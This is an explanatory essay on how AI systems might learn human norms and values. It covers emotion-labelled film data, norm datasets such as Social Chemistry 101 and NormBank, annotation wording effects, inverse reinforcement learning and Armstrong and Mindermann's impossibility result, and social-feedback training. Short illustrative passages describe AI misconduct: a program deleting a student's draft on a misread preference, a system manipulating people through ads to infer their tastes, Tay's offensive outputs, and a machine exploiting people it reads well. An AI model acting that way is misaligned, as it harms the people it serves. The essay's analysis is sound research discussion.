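A program reads a film script and extracts chains of events, each centered on one character. In a film about the man at the counter, his chain might be "pays bill, gets disconnection notice, shouts at clerk, shows receipt." Cameras in the cinema record the viewers' faces, and a second program classifies each face as neutral or as showing one of the six emotions that the psychologist Paul Ekman considered basic: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise.

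The designers then label each event with the emotions it evoked, using either the most common emotion or a distribution that shows how likely the event is to evoke each one. They can also convert emotions into value judgments, counting happiness as positive and anger as negative, so that an AI system can use the data directly to predict which of its possible actions are good. Schoots warned that a small mistake in this conversion could add up to a large error if many people used the dataset, and suggested leaving the data raw if the risk proved too great.

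The entry is only two pages long and doesn't explain how to match facial expressions to the events that caused them. A viewer may laugh a few seconds late, when the next event has begun, or frown at a neighbor's phone. Viewers in a cinema also hear each other laugh and gasp, so their reactions aren't independent.

### One hundred viewers, one scene

Suppose in one scene a clerk testifies in court that her manager has been pocketing customers' cash payments, and she reads out a list of the people he cheated. Of 100 viewers, 45 show anger, 40 show sadness and 15 show nothing.

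If the designers keep only the most common emotion, the label is "anger." That discards the reactions of 55 people, and a scene that angered 95 viewers would get the same label. A small difference in reactions can also change the label. If three of the angry viewers had looked sad instead, the label would have been "sadness," by 43 to 42.

A distribution keeps all three shares: 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. To train a model on it, the designers can use a standard error measure called cross-entropy. For each reaction *k*, let *p*ₖ be the share of viewers who showed it and *q*ₖ the probability that the model predicted:

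loss = −Σ *p*ₖ log *q*ₖ

A model that predicts the exact shares has a loss of 1.01, the lowest possible for this scene. A model that puts 98 percent on anger and 1 percent on each of the others has a loss of 2.54. But if the designers score both models against the single label "anger," the overconfident model has a loss of 0.02 and the accurate one 0.80. Training on the single label therefore rewards a model for assigning almost no probability to sadness, even though some viewers felt sad.

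The Allen Institute for AI applied this idea to written judgments in Scruples, a collection of more than 625,000 ethical judgments of 32,000 real-life anecdotes. Each anecdote comes with the full spread of judgments. The institute also trained a model on Scruples that predicts this spread and estimates how certain the prediction is. The model outputs a positive number for each possible answer. Each number's share of the total is the predicted share of people who would give that answer, and a larger total means more certainty. For the courtroom scene, the outputs (4.5, 4, 1.5) and (45, 40, 15) predict the same split, but the first implies a typical error of about 15 percentage points in the share of angry viewers, and the second an error of about 5. An assistant ought to behave differently when people are clearly divided than when their reactions are hard to predict.

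Even a distribution doesn't show which viewers had which reaction. The 45 angry viewers might mostly be people a company has cheated, in which case the right prediction depends on who is watching.

Treating emotions as judgments of an action causes a worse problem. If anger and sadness each count as −1, the clerk's testimony scores −0.85, even though it may be the most honest act in the film. The viewers are angry at the manager, and they learned about him from the testimony. A system that prefers high-scoring actions would learn to leave the list in a drawer. If the audience then cheers while someone beats up the manager in the parking lot, the beating gets a high score.

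To avoid these mistakes, the designers would have to record whom each viewer was angry at and why, since facial expressions don't show either. Even when the target is clear, a reaction may not reveal what the person values.

### Hidden cameras and straight faces

Schoots suggested Ekman's six emotions partly because people in all cultures supposedly express them the same way, though psychologists dispute how universal those expressions are. Even if the expressions are universal, cultures differ in what makes people angry and in how much anger they may show in public. A viewer who learned as a child to keep a straight face is recorded as neutral, and a model trained on such data might learn to predict that he felt nothing.

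A frown in a dark cinema isn't a sanction either, because nobody sees it. People adjust their reactions for those around them, hiding some and exaggerating others. A machine at a service counter has to learn to read that behavior, but Schoots's method largely removes it.

Schoots did not want viewers to know about the cameras, because knowing might change their expressions. Schoots proposed inviting moviegoers to join an experiment for a small reward and giving them a short questionnaire before the film, so they would think the experiment was over. They would have agreed to take part in an experiment, but not to having their faces recorded.

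According to *On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research*, ethics codes allow researchers to deceive participants only when no honest method is feasible. Researchers must also tell participants about the deception afterward and let them withdraw their data. Schoots's entry includes neither safeguard. Adding them would help, though some people would leave before the explanation, just as some participants in web studies close the browser early. An honest version also looks feasible, since researchers could tell viewers about the cameras and hope they forget them during a two-hour film. If that worked even moderately well, the codes would rule out the covert version.

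### Actors' faces

In *EmpathyNet*, Lim proposed using the faces in the films themselves. A program finds shots in which a face fills more than about a fifth of the screen and cuts out the video with its sound and subtitles, so each clip contains a matching face, voice and text. In one of Lim's tasks, a model sees a face and must pick the matching voice from four recordings. The designers blur the speech so that the words are unintelligible, because otherwise the model could succeed by lip-reading. They also need to choose the wrong answers carefully, because if the face belongs to an angry man, a recording of a different angry man is arguably a right answer too.

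Lim left out ethical labels because annotators agree more readily on whether a face matches a voice than on whether an action is right. Lim had considered and rejected a text dataset of good and bad deeds from Reddit headlines. A program could do equally well on that dataset if the designers swapped every word for a random one, such as "giraffe" for "help," so a high score wouldn't show that it had learned any ethics. Lim hoped that a machine able to read faces and voices could later learn norms from them. For example, a robot that bumps into a woman could detect her annoyance and infer that bumping into people is impolite.

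EmpathyNet's labels are easier to agree on because Lim left out the cause of the emotion, which is the hardest part to label. The dataset would match an angry face with an angry voice, but it wouldn't record what made the person angry. Schoots's data do include the event. A rival entry, *Built-in Artificial Empathy in AI*, would have had several people watch each clip and write down what the person in it sees, hears, thinks and feels. Their notes would supply possible causes, but only as guesses.

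Most of the emotions in Lim's data would also be staged. Actors make feelings easy for an audience to read, while a customer at a counter may be trying to hide that he is close to tears. Lim's own example is the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, laughing as he says that he doesn't want to kill someone. Lim suggested adding documentaries and online videos, which would help somewhat, though people also perform when they know they are being filmed. Staged emotion bothered Lim less than it might bother others, because Lim thought that whether a machine shows empathy might matter far more than whether it has any, which is an argument for what Hochschild calls surface acting.

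### Worley's case against a fixed dataset

G Gordon Worley, who won the contest, argued against building a fixed dataset. People learn norms by acting and seeing how others respond, and Worley saw no reason to expect machines to be different. Small children are so eager to learn norms that they often infer a rule where there is none.

Worley proposed that machines learn while doing other tasks. For example, a voice assistant would help its owner with errands, and the owner would tell it when a different action would have been better. The assistant would also signal how sophisticated it was, so that people could adjust their corrections. Owners would start a new assistant on simple rules, just as parents tell a small child never to hit anyone and leave self-defense for later.

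This approach addresses the main weakness of the other entries, because the machine would learn from how people respond to its own behavior. But Worley assumed that the machine would already have a motivation to learn norms and left open how to give it one. The machine would also learn only as fast as people corrected it. And an owner's preferences aren't necessarily norms. Someone who enjoys insults could train an assistant that also insults visitors. Worley wanted feedback from several cultures and admitted that it would conflict.

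Even so, chatbot companies now do something close to what Worley proposed when they collect ratings from people who are using their products for some other purpose. These ratings have the weakness just mentioned, because each records what pleased one user.

### What became of EthicsNet

In September 2018 EthicsNet gave Worley first prize and named Lim an "honorable contender." Schoots wasn't among the five winners. EthicsNet then offered a browser extension that let volunteers annotate web pages, photos and videos. Hack4Impact UIUC, a student group that later reworked the annotation tool, reported that the tool's purpose was unclear and that users felt little motivation to complete the task. EthicsNet last updated the extension in April 2022, and in August 2026 the Chrome store listed four users for it.

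The project shifted from collecting examples to recording individual preferences. *Personal Fine-Tuning Implementations for AI Value Alignment*, by Nguyen, Pan and Watson, describes three attempts to do this. The first felt like an academic survey and had many bugs. The second replaced the survey with a chat, but about 20 percent of users reported losing interest after a few questions. The third, from March 2024, asked people which of two statements they agreed with more.

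Watson writes on the *Projects* page of a personal website that EthicsNet "spawned" a platform called Creed Space. *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Users choose written sets of rules, such as a vegan or religious diet, and a supervising program checks an AI agent's plans against them. In 2018 EthicsNet had insisted that principles alone could not advance the field and that machines needed examples. Written rules are much easier to collect than examples, but they have the same gaps as the clerk's handbook.

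### Social Chemistry 101 and NormBank

Other researchers built large collections by asking people to write. For *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), Forbes, Hwang and colleagues gathered 104,000 one-sentence situations from Reddit forums, the Dear Abby advice column and a set of short stories. Crowd workers then wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about these situations, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am." The researchers told the workers to explain the basics of social norms as they would to a five-year-old.

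A situation can have several rules that are in tension with each other. For "Punching a friend who stole from me," the rules include that it is unacceptable to injure a person and that it is OK to want revenge. Workers also labeled the rules and the actions in them on 12 attributes, including how many people would agree, whether the action is legal and how much pressure people feel to do or avoid it. Labeling agreement and pressure separately is useful because most people might think it good to bring a new neighbor a cake, for instance, without feeling any pressure to do so.

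Forbes and colleagues limited the collection to the norms of English-speaking North America. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022), which later used the collection, reports that many situations had only a few rules, most of which supported one side of the dispute. Its researchers added rules for the other side by replacing judgment words with their opposites. Forbes and colleagues had told their workers to avoid such inversions because they add little information.

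Someone who writes a rule against running a blender at 5 a.m. might just groan if they heard one at that hour. People who are asked for a rule have to make an implicit norm explicit, and they leave out most of the exceptions.

Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) tried to capture exceptions to general norms in *NORMBANK*. They gave workers a behavior in a setting and asked when it would be expected, okay or unexpected. Spitting at a dentist's office, for example, is unexpected from the dentist and from a patient who is checking in. They collected 155,000 norms tied to settings, roles and other conditions. Combining conditions can change whether a behavior is acceptable. It's normally okay to drink soda while working, and it's okay for a waiter to drink soda, but a waiter shouldn't drink soda while working.

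Ziems and colleagues compared entries in their NormBank dataset with the judgments of Delphi, an earlier system trained on collections like Social Chemistry 101. Delphi labeled yelling and clenching one's fists inappropriate, while NormBank lists the same behavior as acceptable for people on a roller coaster.

When other people checked a sample of NormBank, they judged only 55 percent of the human-written situations correct. Some of the disagreement came from differences in knowledge. One annotator marked honoring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians at the Cambodian New Year, while another, who didn't know the tradition, marked it as unexpected. All the annotators lived in the United States, so NormBank probably has many gaps of this kind.

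Given a few examples, the best version of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, wrote situations that evaluators judged correct 61 percent of the time, more often than those written by the human annotators. Ziems and colleagues suspect that GPT-3 stuck to more conventional cases, which are easier to get right. Even so, there was less reason to pay people to write down ordinary norms once a model could do it about as well.

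Both collections now matter mainly as history and reference material. Current models learn most such norms in pretraining, and developers shape their behavior through ratings, written principles, or the choice of training text. Looking up norms in NormBank also barely improved Gemini 3 Pro's compliance in the NormAct experiment.

Among other datasets from those years, Scruples kept the disagreement in people's judgments. Moral Stories, which *AI for identifying social norm violation* used to test its models, pairs each norm with one action that follows it and another that breaks it, and gives the consequences of each. But machine ethics still has no shared benchmark comparable to ImageNet. *A Use Case Library for Machine Ethics* (2026), an outline for a research project, notes that researchers have tested most systems on only one or two simple problems, and that the correct answer is often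 unclear.

### Asking about facts or about rules

The wording of the questions put to paid annotators matters more than it seems. For *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) invented four codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for apartment buildings and a set of rules for online comments. Each code prohibited three features. According to the University of Toronto's account of the study, the pet code concerned dogs that were large, poorly groomed or aggressive.

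One group of people looked at pictures or comments and said whether each contained features that a rule prohibited, without knowing about the rule. If someone reported at least one of these features, the researchers counted that as a judgment that the item broke the rule. Another group read the rule and said whether each item broke it. Each rule had 2,000 items, and 20 people in each group labeled each item. Logically, the two methods should give the same results.

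The factual questions produced more violations under all four codes. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. Suppose 12 of 20 people call a dog large when asked about its size, but only 8 say it breaks a rule against large dogs. A system that follows the majority would ban the dog if its designers had asked about size, and admit it if they had asked about the rule.

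The researchers ruled out some simple explanations. Telling the first group about the setting, for instance that the question was about dogs in small indoor spaces, didn't close the gap. In the second group, it made no significant difference whether people judged the violation before or after identifying the features. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when judging a violation because a wrong answer could hurt someone, unlike a wrong answer about a dog's size. That is plausible, but they didn't test it directly.

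The researchers then trained models on each set of labels and tested them on new items, using people's direct judgments of whether an item broke the rule as the correct answers. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and found too many violations. Using factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40 percent of the training labels or discarding at least half the data. For online comments, switching to a larger model improved accuracy by 2.1 percent, while training the small model on direct judgments improved it by 5.5 percent.

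This test favors the models trained on direct judgments, because the same kind of judgment defined the correct answers. It shows that factual labels are a poor guide to what people will call a violation, but not that people are right to be lenient. Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which way of judging is better. At the electricity company's counter, though, leniency seems sensible. A system trained to end conversations when it detects shouting and insults would cut off the man who has just called the clerk a thief, whereas the clerk noticed both the shouting and the insult and kept listening.

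Even the people who judged violations directly weren't reacting as they would in ordinary life. They were looking at a picture of a dog that nobody planned to bring into their building, and they had time to think. If Haidt is right about moral judgment, people are likely to construct reasons under these conditions, and their labels may not match how they would react if the dog growled at them in the elevator. But if Fine is right, they may use the extra time to correct a hasty first impression. A designer could have some annotators respond at once and others after a pause, and keep the two sets of labels apart. Someone would then have to decide which set the machine should copy where they disagreed.

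## Working out what people value from how they react

Suppose a clerk at an electricity company, who usually keeps her temper, snaps at a customer, "I've told you three times," while a microphone records the conversation as training data. Her remark might express something she values, such as fairness to the people waiting behind him. It might also be a lapse she later regrets, or a habit she picked up from an older colleague that serves no purpose. A machine should probably learn the value, avoid the lapse and ignore the habit, but the recording would sound the same in all three cases.

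More recordings would show how often she snaps and at whom. They wouldn't show which of those times she meant it.

### Three explanations for one clerk

Researchers who infer goals from behavior often start with a noisy-choice model. Economists and machine-learning researchers developed versions of it independently, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The model assumes that people usually choose the option they value more, and that they make fewer exceptions as the difference in value grows. If the clerk can stay calm or snap, and *U* is the value she places on each option, then:

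*P*(calm) = e^(β*U*(calm)) / (e^(β*U*(calm)) + e^(β*U*(snap)))

Here β stands for her rationality, meaning how reliably her choices follow her values. At zero she might as well toss a coin, and at a very high β she nearly always takes the option she prefers. A negative β describes someone who tends to pick the option she likes less. Rearranging the formula gives:

β × (*U*(calm) − *U*(snap)) = ln(*P*(calm) / *P*(snap))

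Suppose recordings show that a woman stays calm in 70 percent of difficult conversations and snaps in 30 percent. In this model, her rationality multiplied by her preference for staying calm equals ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Both values are unknown, and we can work out only their product from the recordings.

| Explanation | Rationality | Preference for calm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild preference, held consistently | 5 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
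| Strong preference, held erratically | 0.1 | 8.5 | 0.85 |
| Reversed preference, pursued backward | −5 | −0.17 | 0.85 |

If the clerk only mildly prefers to stay calm, she doesn't much mind having snapped. If she strongly prefers to stay calm, she is bad at it and would benefit from a machine that helped her pause before answering. If her preference is reversed, she wants to snap at everyone and keeps failing to do so. This last explanation fits the recordings exactly as well as the other two, though nobody would believe it about a real clerk.

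Economists usually interpret the noise differently. Rawat and Rust describe them as assuming that the person always picks the best option, partly for reasons the observer can't see. On that view, the 30 percent aren't lapses. Those customers may have muttered something at the trainee that the microphone missed.

### Why simplicity doesn't pick the right one

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result. They describe a person as a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is a reward function that represents the person's goals and *p* is a planner that turns those goals into behavior. The planner contains all the person's good sense and all their biases. An observer sees only the behavior, *p*(*R*). For simplicity, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in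 every situation, so watching longer would add no information.

Even then, any goal is consistent with any behavior, because there is always a possible planner that ignores the goal and produces the behavior. The proof takes one line. The paper's surprising result is that preferring the simplest theory doesn't help here, although that is how scientists normally rule out the many absurd theories that fit any set of data.

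Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits the clerk has to generate all her behavior, so it can't be much simpler than that behavior. Some absurd pairs come close to that minimum. One is a clerk with no goals who just behaves as she does, which is an extreme version of the habit explanation. Another is a clerk whose only goal at each moment is to do exactly what she is doing.

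The most troubling pair reverses both parts of the correct one. If −*p* is the planner that treats every goal as its opposite, then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), because the two minus signs cancel. Adding them makes the program only slightly longer. So whatever the correct description of the clerk is, a description with exactly the opposite goals is about as simple and predicts the same behavior. A machine that acted on the reversed description would make her life worse.

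The result depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right pair is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages in which basic operations, such as adding a minus sign, take little code. They also argue, without proving it, that the sensible description is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify the strength of every bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that people have long looked for a simple method of separating goals from biases without finding one, which is only suggestive evidence. The reversed pair is a problem even if this argument fails.

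However, people constantly infer each other's goals and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which goals are reasonable and what counts as a mistake. The theorem shows that somebody has to supply such assumptions, but it doesn't rule out a machine learning what people value.

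### Supplying the assumptions

The most common assumption is that people are fairly good at getting what they want, and it works well where it is true. Rawat and Rust cite a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. The developers could safely assume that drivers were trying to take good routes. Such an assumption is harder to make when people lose their tempers, because we are trying to learn how far their behavior falls short of what they want.

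*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a graduate student who allows two weeks for a paper, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work. A program built on the wrong assumption about the student's bias might infer that the student enjoys writing all night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

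Shah and colleagues tried to train a neural network to learn the biases of simulated people moving around small grids. They either assumed that these people were close to rational or gave the network their goals for some of the tasks. Learning the bias sometimes beat assuming the wrong one, but the network planned so inaccurately that its errors outweighed the benefit. Networks have improved a lot since 2019, so that drawback may have shrunk, but the method still needs either the assumption of near-rationality or some known goals.

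If we know one thing a person wants, we can work out how much they value another. Suppose the company starts paying the clerk $5 for each difficult conversation in which she stays calm, and her rate rises from 70 to 80 percent. The right-hand side of the equation goes from 0.85 to ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The $5 therefore adds 0.54, or about 0.11 per dollar. Dividing 0.85 by 0.11 shows that staying calm was already worth about $8 to her. But the calculation assumes that she wants the money. If she hated money and consistently acted against her own preferences, the same figures would mean that she disliked staying calm as much as she disliked receiving $8.

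*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning to get what they want. If an observer assumes only that their average loss from mistakes shrinks over time, it can learn which action they prefer in each situation, but in general it learns nothing about how they rank the others. In the clerk's case, it would learn that she prefers to stay calm, but not whether she would rather snap or walk away. An observer that assumes noisy choice can estimate the whole ranking, but this assumption requires people to judge the value of every option perfectly, which the paper acknowledges real people don't do.

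*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible people would leave identical records but want different things, any method that infers what they want from the records alone will be right at most half the time for at least one of them. An observer can tell them apart using reliable statements from the person, experiments or well-founded assumptions.

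*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out when an experiment helps. Suppose a gentle tone calms 80 percent of the clerk's angry customers, but she overlooks a quarter of her successes. She will conclude that it works only 60 percent of the time. If she misjudges her other approaches in the same way, her pattern of choices will match that of a clerk who notices every success but whose approaches really are that much less effective. Someone who sees only their choices can only guess which clerk is which.

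Biechy and colleagues propose making one approach fail many times in a row. An unbiased person gives up on it, while someone who is already confident in it and has a strong confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps using it. But this experiment won't identify the clerk who overlooks her successes, because she notices failures as well as anyone. It would also require sending her a series of actors who stay furious whatever she does. Experiments can also change people. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative ads and then infers from their purchases that they really like the products.

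Evidence about a person's internal reasoning might also help. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet, even though he is betting as if his hand were even stronger. She may want the money and trust the odds, or she may be in love with Bob, trust his confidence and want him to win. If Alice were a program, a programmer could check whether she had calculated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. That check works only if the program's parts are labelled accurately, and the parts of a brain don't come with labels for what they do.

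Language models have changed this problem because they learn from text full of people explaining each other's behavior. A model trained on thousands of apologies for bad days is very unlikely to infer that the clerk wants to bully people and usually fails. It has probably learned many of the shared assumptions that the theorem shows a machine needs. It will also have learned bad ones, such as the assumption that the same outburst comes from stress in one kind of person and bad character in another.

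### Regret, apologies and direct questions

Another option is to ask the clerk, or to notice that she apologized. Armstrong examined this idea in a series of blog posts. In one, *Normative assumptions: regret*, a person receives either a sword or an iPhone at random, and says they are happy to get the sword and unhappy to get the phone. A machine that treats expressed regret as accurate can infer that the person prefers the sword.

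Even that assumption doesn't rule out a perfectly irrational person who wants the sword, wants to lie about it and botches the lie every time. But if the person also goes out of their way to get swords, the irrational explanation requires them to be competent at getting what they want and hopeless at lying about it. That is more complicated than the ordinary explanation, so a preference for simple theories now helps to choose between the two. *Normative assumptions need not be complex* adds that a simple assumption can be enough to single out a very complicated set of goals.

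How much an expression of regret reveals about someone's values depends on the setting, though. People thank a beloved but formal aunt even for presents they dislike. Similarly, the clerk's employer may require her to apologize, in which case her apology is evidence of her job's feeling rules rather than her values. An apology to a colleague in the break room is better evidence of her values, and so is a change in how she treats the next customer.

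Asking her directly has a similar problem. As Armstrong notes in *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives*, people lie and misjudge themselves, and a label that marks an answer as honest is just another human answer. If Haidt is right that people mostly come up with reasons after they judge, her explanation may be a defense she invented on the spot. So a good interviewer would ask whether she stands by what she said, rather than why she said it, and would ask again a week later.

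Armstrong also asks how people tell a bias from a value. If an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for a product, everyone calls it a bias. If the buyer offers less because the seller insulted them, that seems more reasonable, and entirely reasonable if the insult was public. People appear to be judging which influences ought to matter. They would likewise call it a lapse if the clerk snapped because the office was hot, but not if she snapped because the man had insulted the trainee. A designer can therefore learn something about what people value by recording what came before a reaction and asking people whether it was a good reason. Armstrong admits in *Figuring out what Alice wants, part I* that assumptions like these look rather ad hoc, and different people and cultures would fill in the details differently.

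### Feelings that lag behind

People sometimes have sincere reactions that they wouldn't stand by. *Why Moral Progress is Annoying*, an essay for a general audience by the philosophers Westra and Kelly (2024), describes someone who loves animals and would step in if a neighbor mistreated a dog, but rolls their eyes when a vegan at the table starts to talk about bacon. Westra and Kelly trace the irritation to what they call norm psychology, the mental machinery that keeps people in step with local norms. Social life feels effortless when a person's habits match the norms around them, but a mismatch makes it feel awkward and tiring, an experience they call affective friction.

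Travelers feel this friction abroad, and people feel it at home when norms change. Someone can agree that using a colleague's preferred pronouns is a simple way to show respect and still find it an effort, just as an American in London can know which way to look for traffic and still look the wrong way. Being corrected adds embarrassment, which can turn into resentment. The reaction is a sign that the norm is unfamiliar, but Westra and Kelly argue that it isn't evidence of whether the norm is good, because people adapt to just and unjust norms through the same psychological processes.

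Suppose an electricity company tells its clerks to stop asking customers for their "husband's account number." One clerk agrees completely, but for two months she sighs whenever she has to rephrase the question. An AI system trained on her sighs would wrongly learn that the new wording violates a norm.

Irritation that fades was probably friction, but its fading doesn't show that the new norm is better, since people also get used to bad norms. Westra and Kelly consider the objection that friction protects a society from harmful changes, as an immune system does. They reply that it sometimes does, but that it resists good changes as well as harmful ones. Their essay argues from the function of norm psychology and offers no measurements, so the claim that friction is no evidence of whether a norm is good may be too strong. But even a weak version of that claim would make raw irritation poor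 training data while norms are changing.

Westra and Kelly accept the philosopher Céline Leboeuf's argument that anger is often a fitting response for people who live with racism. They distinguish this anger, which responds to a lasting injustice, from anger at unfamiliar rules. The two may feel the same to the person who is angry. If so, a machine could not use camera footage or a sincere report of anger to tell which kind it was.

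### What the machine should copy

Even with a complete account of people's values, lapses and habits, we would still have to decide which of them a machine should learn. Suppose the recordings from the whole office show that clerks snap at 20 percent of customers with a local accent and 40 percent of customers with a foreign accent. The clerks haven't noticed the difference, and no colleague has ever frowned at it.

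The simplest policy is to copy what people do. As Rawat and Rust note, imitation requires only a record of situations and actions, and doesn't assume the actions were good. The impossibility result doesn't affect it because the machine never has to separate goals from mistakes. Imitation also preserves skills that people can't put into words, such as knowing when to ask for the receipt. But a faithful copy would also reproduce people's faults, such as snapping at foreign customers twice as often as at others.

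Always choosing the most common response would fix the problem in this office, because clerks stay calm with most customers in both groups. But in an office where clerks snapped at 60 percent of foreign customers, the same policy would make the machine snap at all of them. Olson (2022), in *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, uses the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from people on Twitter. Within 15 hours, Tay had called feminism a "cult" and professed to love it. Microsoft took Tay down the day it was released.

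A second possibility is to copy what people endorse on reflection. Most of the clerks would be ashamed of the figures if someone showed them, and a machine built on their considered views would treat the two groups alike. It would also ignore the clerk's sighs about the new wording, since she agrees with the change. The most ambitious version is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition," in which an AI system would pursue what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together.

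Reflection doesn't produce stable answers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed how people described their own values, and a study of a gambling puzzle in which some people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. Someone has to decide how long people should reflect and what they should read first, and those decisions may determine the answer. Reflection could also remove some of the skill, because a clerk who thinks carefully about good service may end up endorsing the handbook over their own practical judgment.

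*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that designers shouldn't treat preferences as the foundation of alignment. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, share that doubt and propose that machines fit the norms of each community. They borrow an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a patchwork quilt rather than getting a clearer view of some deep truth. The patches are communities, and the stitches are the courts, legislatures, customs and habits of compromise that keep them together even when people disagree about nearly everything. For example, members of opposing parties can pass laws together without sharing values, as long as they follow the legislature's rules.

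Leibo and colleagues reject the idea that ideal reasoners would eventually agree on one ethics, pointing out that many disagreements persist despite education, information and time to think. They also warn that building one supposedly correct set of values into powerful machines could become coercive. They propose that machines should receive detailed information about their setting, let communities adjust them, keep learning from approval and disapproval, and answer to several overlapping authorities. A mildly offensive joke might then be fine from a comedy-writing assistant but unacceptable from a technical support assistant. They argue that a single system that has to suit every setting ends up bland.

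Their evidence about disagreement is weaker than they suggest. Persistent disagreement among real people shows little about what people would conclude under ideal conditions, which nobody has observed. Their practical point still holds, because machines also have to work among real people.

The more serious objection is that a machine may conform to harmful norms. Westra and Kelly cite a 1975 newspaper report that employers told women who complained of sexual harassment that they were prudish and couldn't take a joke. A machine that fitted the norms of those offices would have told the women the same. Leibo and colleagues call their view pragmatism, not relativism, because it aims to keep conflict from tearing a society apart. But an office can be stable while it treats some of its members badly, especially if they are too few or too frightened to cause a conflict. Overlapping authorities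 would help where a court or regulator objects to what the office accepts, but not where they share its prejudice or where, as with the accents, nobody has noticed the problem.

In *A Formal Theory of Norms*, Olson (2025) would let machines learn norms from people, but only within fixed moral limits. Olson compares a machine that learns only from others to Gullible Joe, who believes whatever his friends tell him. If something they tell him turns out to be true, he was merely lucky. A machine that learns "do not harm people" from its trainers is lucky in the same way, because it would have learned the opposite from worse trainers.

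Olson's remedy is to give the machine a small set of very general moral axioms and a procedure for reasoning from them. Suppose everyone around the machine says that driving drunk is fine. The machine can derive that it is wrong from the axiom that harming people is wrong and the fact that drunk driving harms people, so it rejects what it heard. The derivation fails in a video game, where a crash hurts nobody, so the machine can adopt the local norm there. It follows other people's norms only when its axioms don't settle the question. It can therefore learn when to wear a suit, for example, without learning cruelty from the people around it.

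The 2022 paper also proposes a test in which researchers train a machine on ordinary moral judgments and then on reversed ones, such as "you can harm others in a coffeeshop." The reversed training should change the machine's judgments about conventions but not those about harm.

Olson concedes that the axioms, like training data, come from people, but argues that a few very abstract principles are less likely than a mass of data to reflect one society's prejudices. Olson isn't sure that this answers the objection, and also assumes that an objective morality exists, which Leibo and colleagues would dispute. Even an axiom that nearly everyone accepts needs interpretation. For example, a rule against injuring people has to allow for a surgeon who cuts patients open with their consent. Olson suggests that the system might give reasons for and against an action and leave the final judgment to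 a person.

In practice, the two proposals overlap. Leibo and colleagues would have the company that provides the underlying model keep basic safety limits while others adapt it to their communities. They would regard those limits as something people negotiated, while Olson would regard them as true. Either way, the limits have to be specific enough to apply at the counter. An axiom against harm forbids the machine to threaten a customer, but it gives little guidance on when to ask for a receipt. It covers the difference in how clerks treat customers with different accents only if someone has measured that difference and the machine treats speaking sharply to one group twice as often as to another as a harm.

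## Learning a group's unwritten rules from its disapproval

Some researchers think machines should learn norms as a new employee does, by joining a group and noticing what draws disapproval. For example, a new clerk at an electricity company probably learns in her first week when to ask an angry customer for his receipt. She might see a colleague ask too early, the customer get angrier, and an older clerk wince.

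*Alignment is social* (Hadfield, 2025) bases its case for learning norms from a group's disapproval on how human groups work. Hadfield objects to the usual approach, in which developers extract preferences from people's ratings, or principles from a document, and build them into a model. Hadfield describes norms as patterns that a group settles into as its members respond to each other, rather than fixed facts that a developer can collect. These patterns can shift quickly, as mask norms did during the COVID pandemic. A person who enters an unfamiliar community can still work out what its members accept, and Hadfield argues that no list of norms can replace this ability, or normative competence.

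Hadfield also thinks that most models of norms are wrongly based on what people do. In Hadfield's view, a learner should look at what people punish and whom they consult before deciding to punish, such as a group of elders or a court. This would help a newcomer tell a norm, such as lining up for coffee, from a habit, such as putting milk in it.

After the talk, an audience member asked whether each person carries a model of these shared norms that developers could extract with ordinary training on ratings. Hadfield agreed that people have such a model but said they keep updating it, so a machine that has learned the norms once still needs something like sensors. That is a good answer for norms that are local or change quickly, but it matters less for norms that change slowly. The norm against shouting at strangers, for example, will probably outlast several generations of language models,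 and models already predict norms like that well from text.

*Socialisation approach to AI value acquisition* (Janhonen, 2023) starts from child development. Infants respond to an approving or disapproving tone of voice long before they can understand reasons, and Janhonen proposes that machines begin there too. A machine would have to recognize disapproval in faces, voices and posture, and then adjust its behavior in response. It could do this, for example, through a "social error function" that measures the gap between what people wanted and what the machine did. Janhonen requires the adjustment as well as the recognition because a machine could read people perfectly and use the skill to exploit them. The paper reports no experiment and leaves open how to make a machine care about disapproval.

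### A hundred chatbots on a grid

*Training Socially Aligned Language Models in Simulated Human Society* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to train a model on social feedback, using language-model agents instead of people. The researchers built three small societies, each with 100 agents on a ten-by-ten grid. One agent would answer a contentious question, its neighbors would rate the answer and explain their ratings, and the agent would then revise it. The researchers turned the records into 169,000 training examples.

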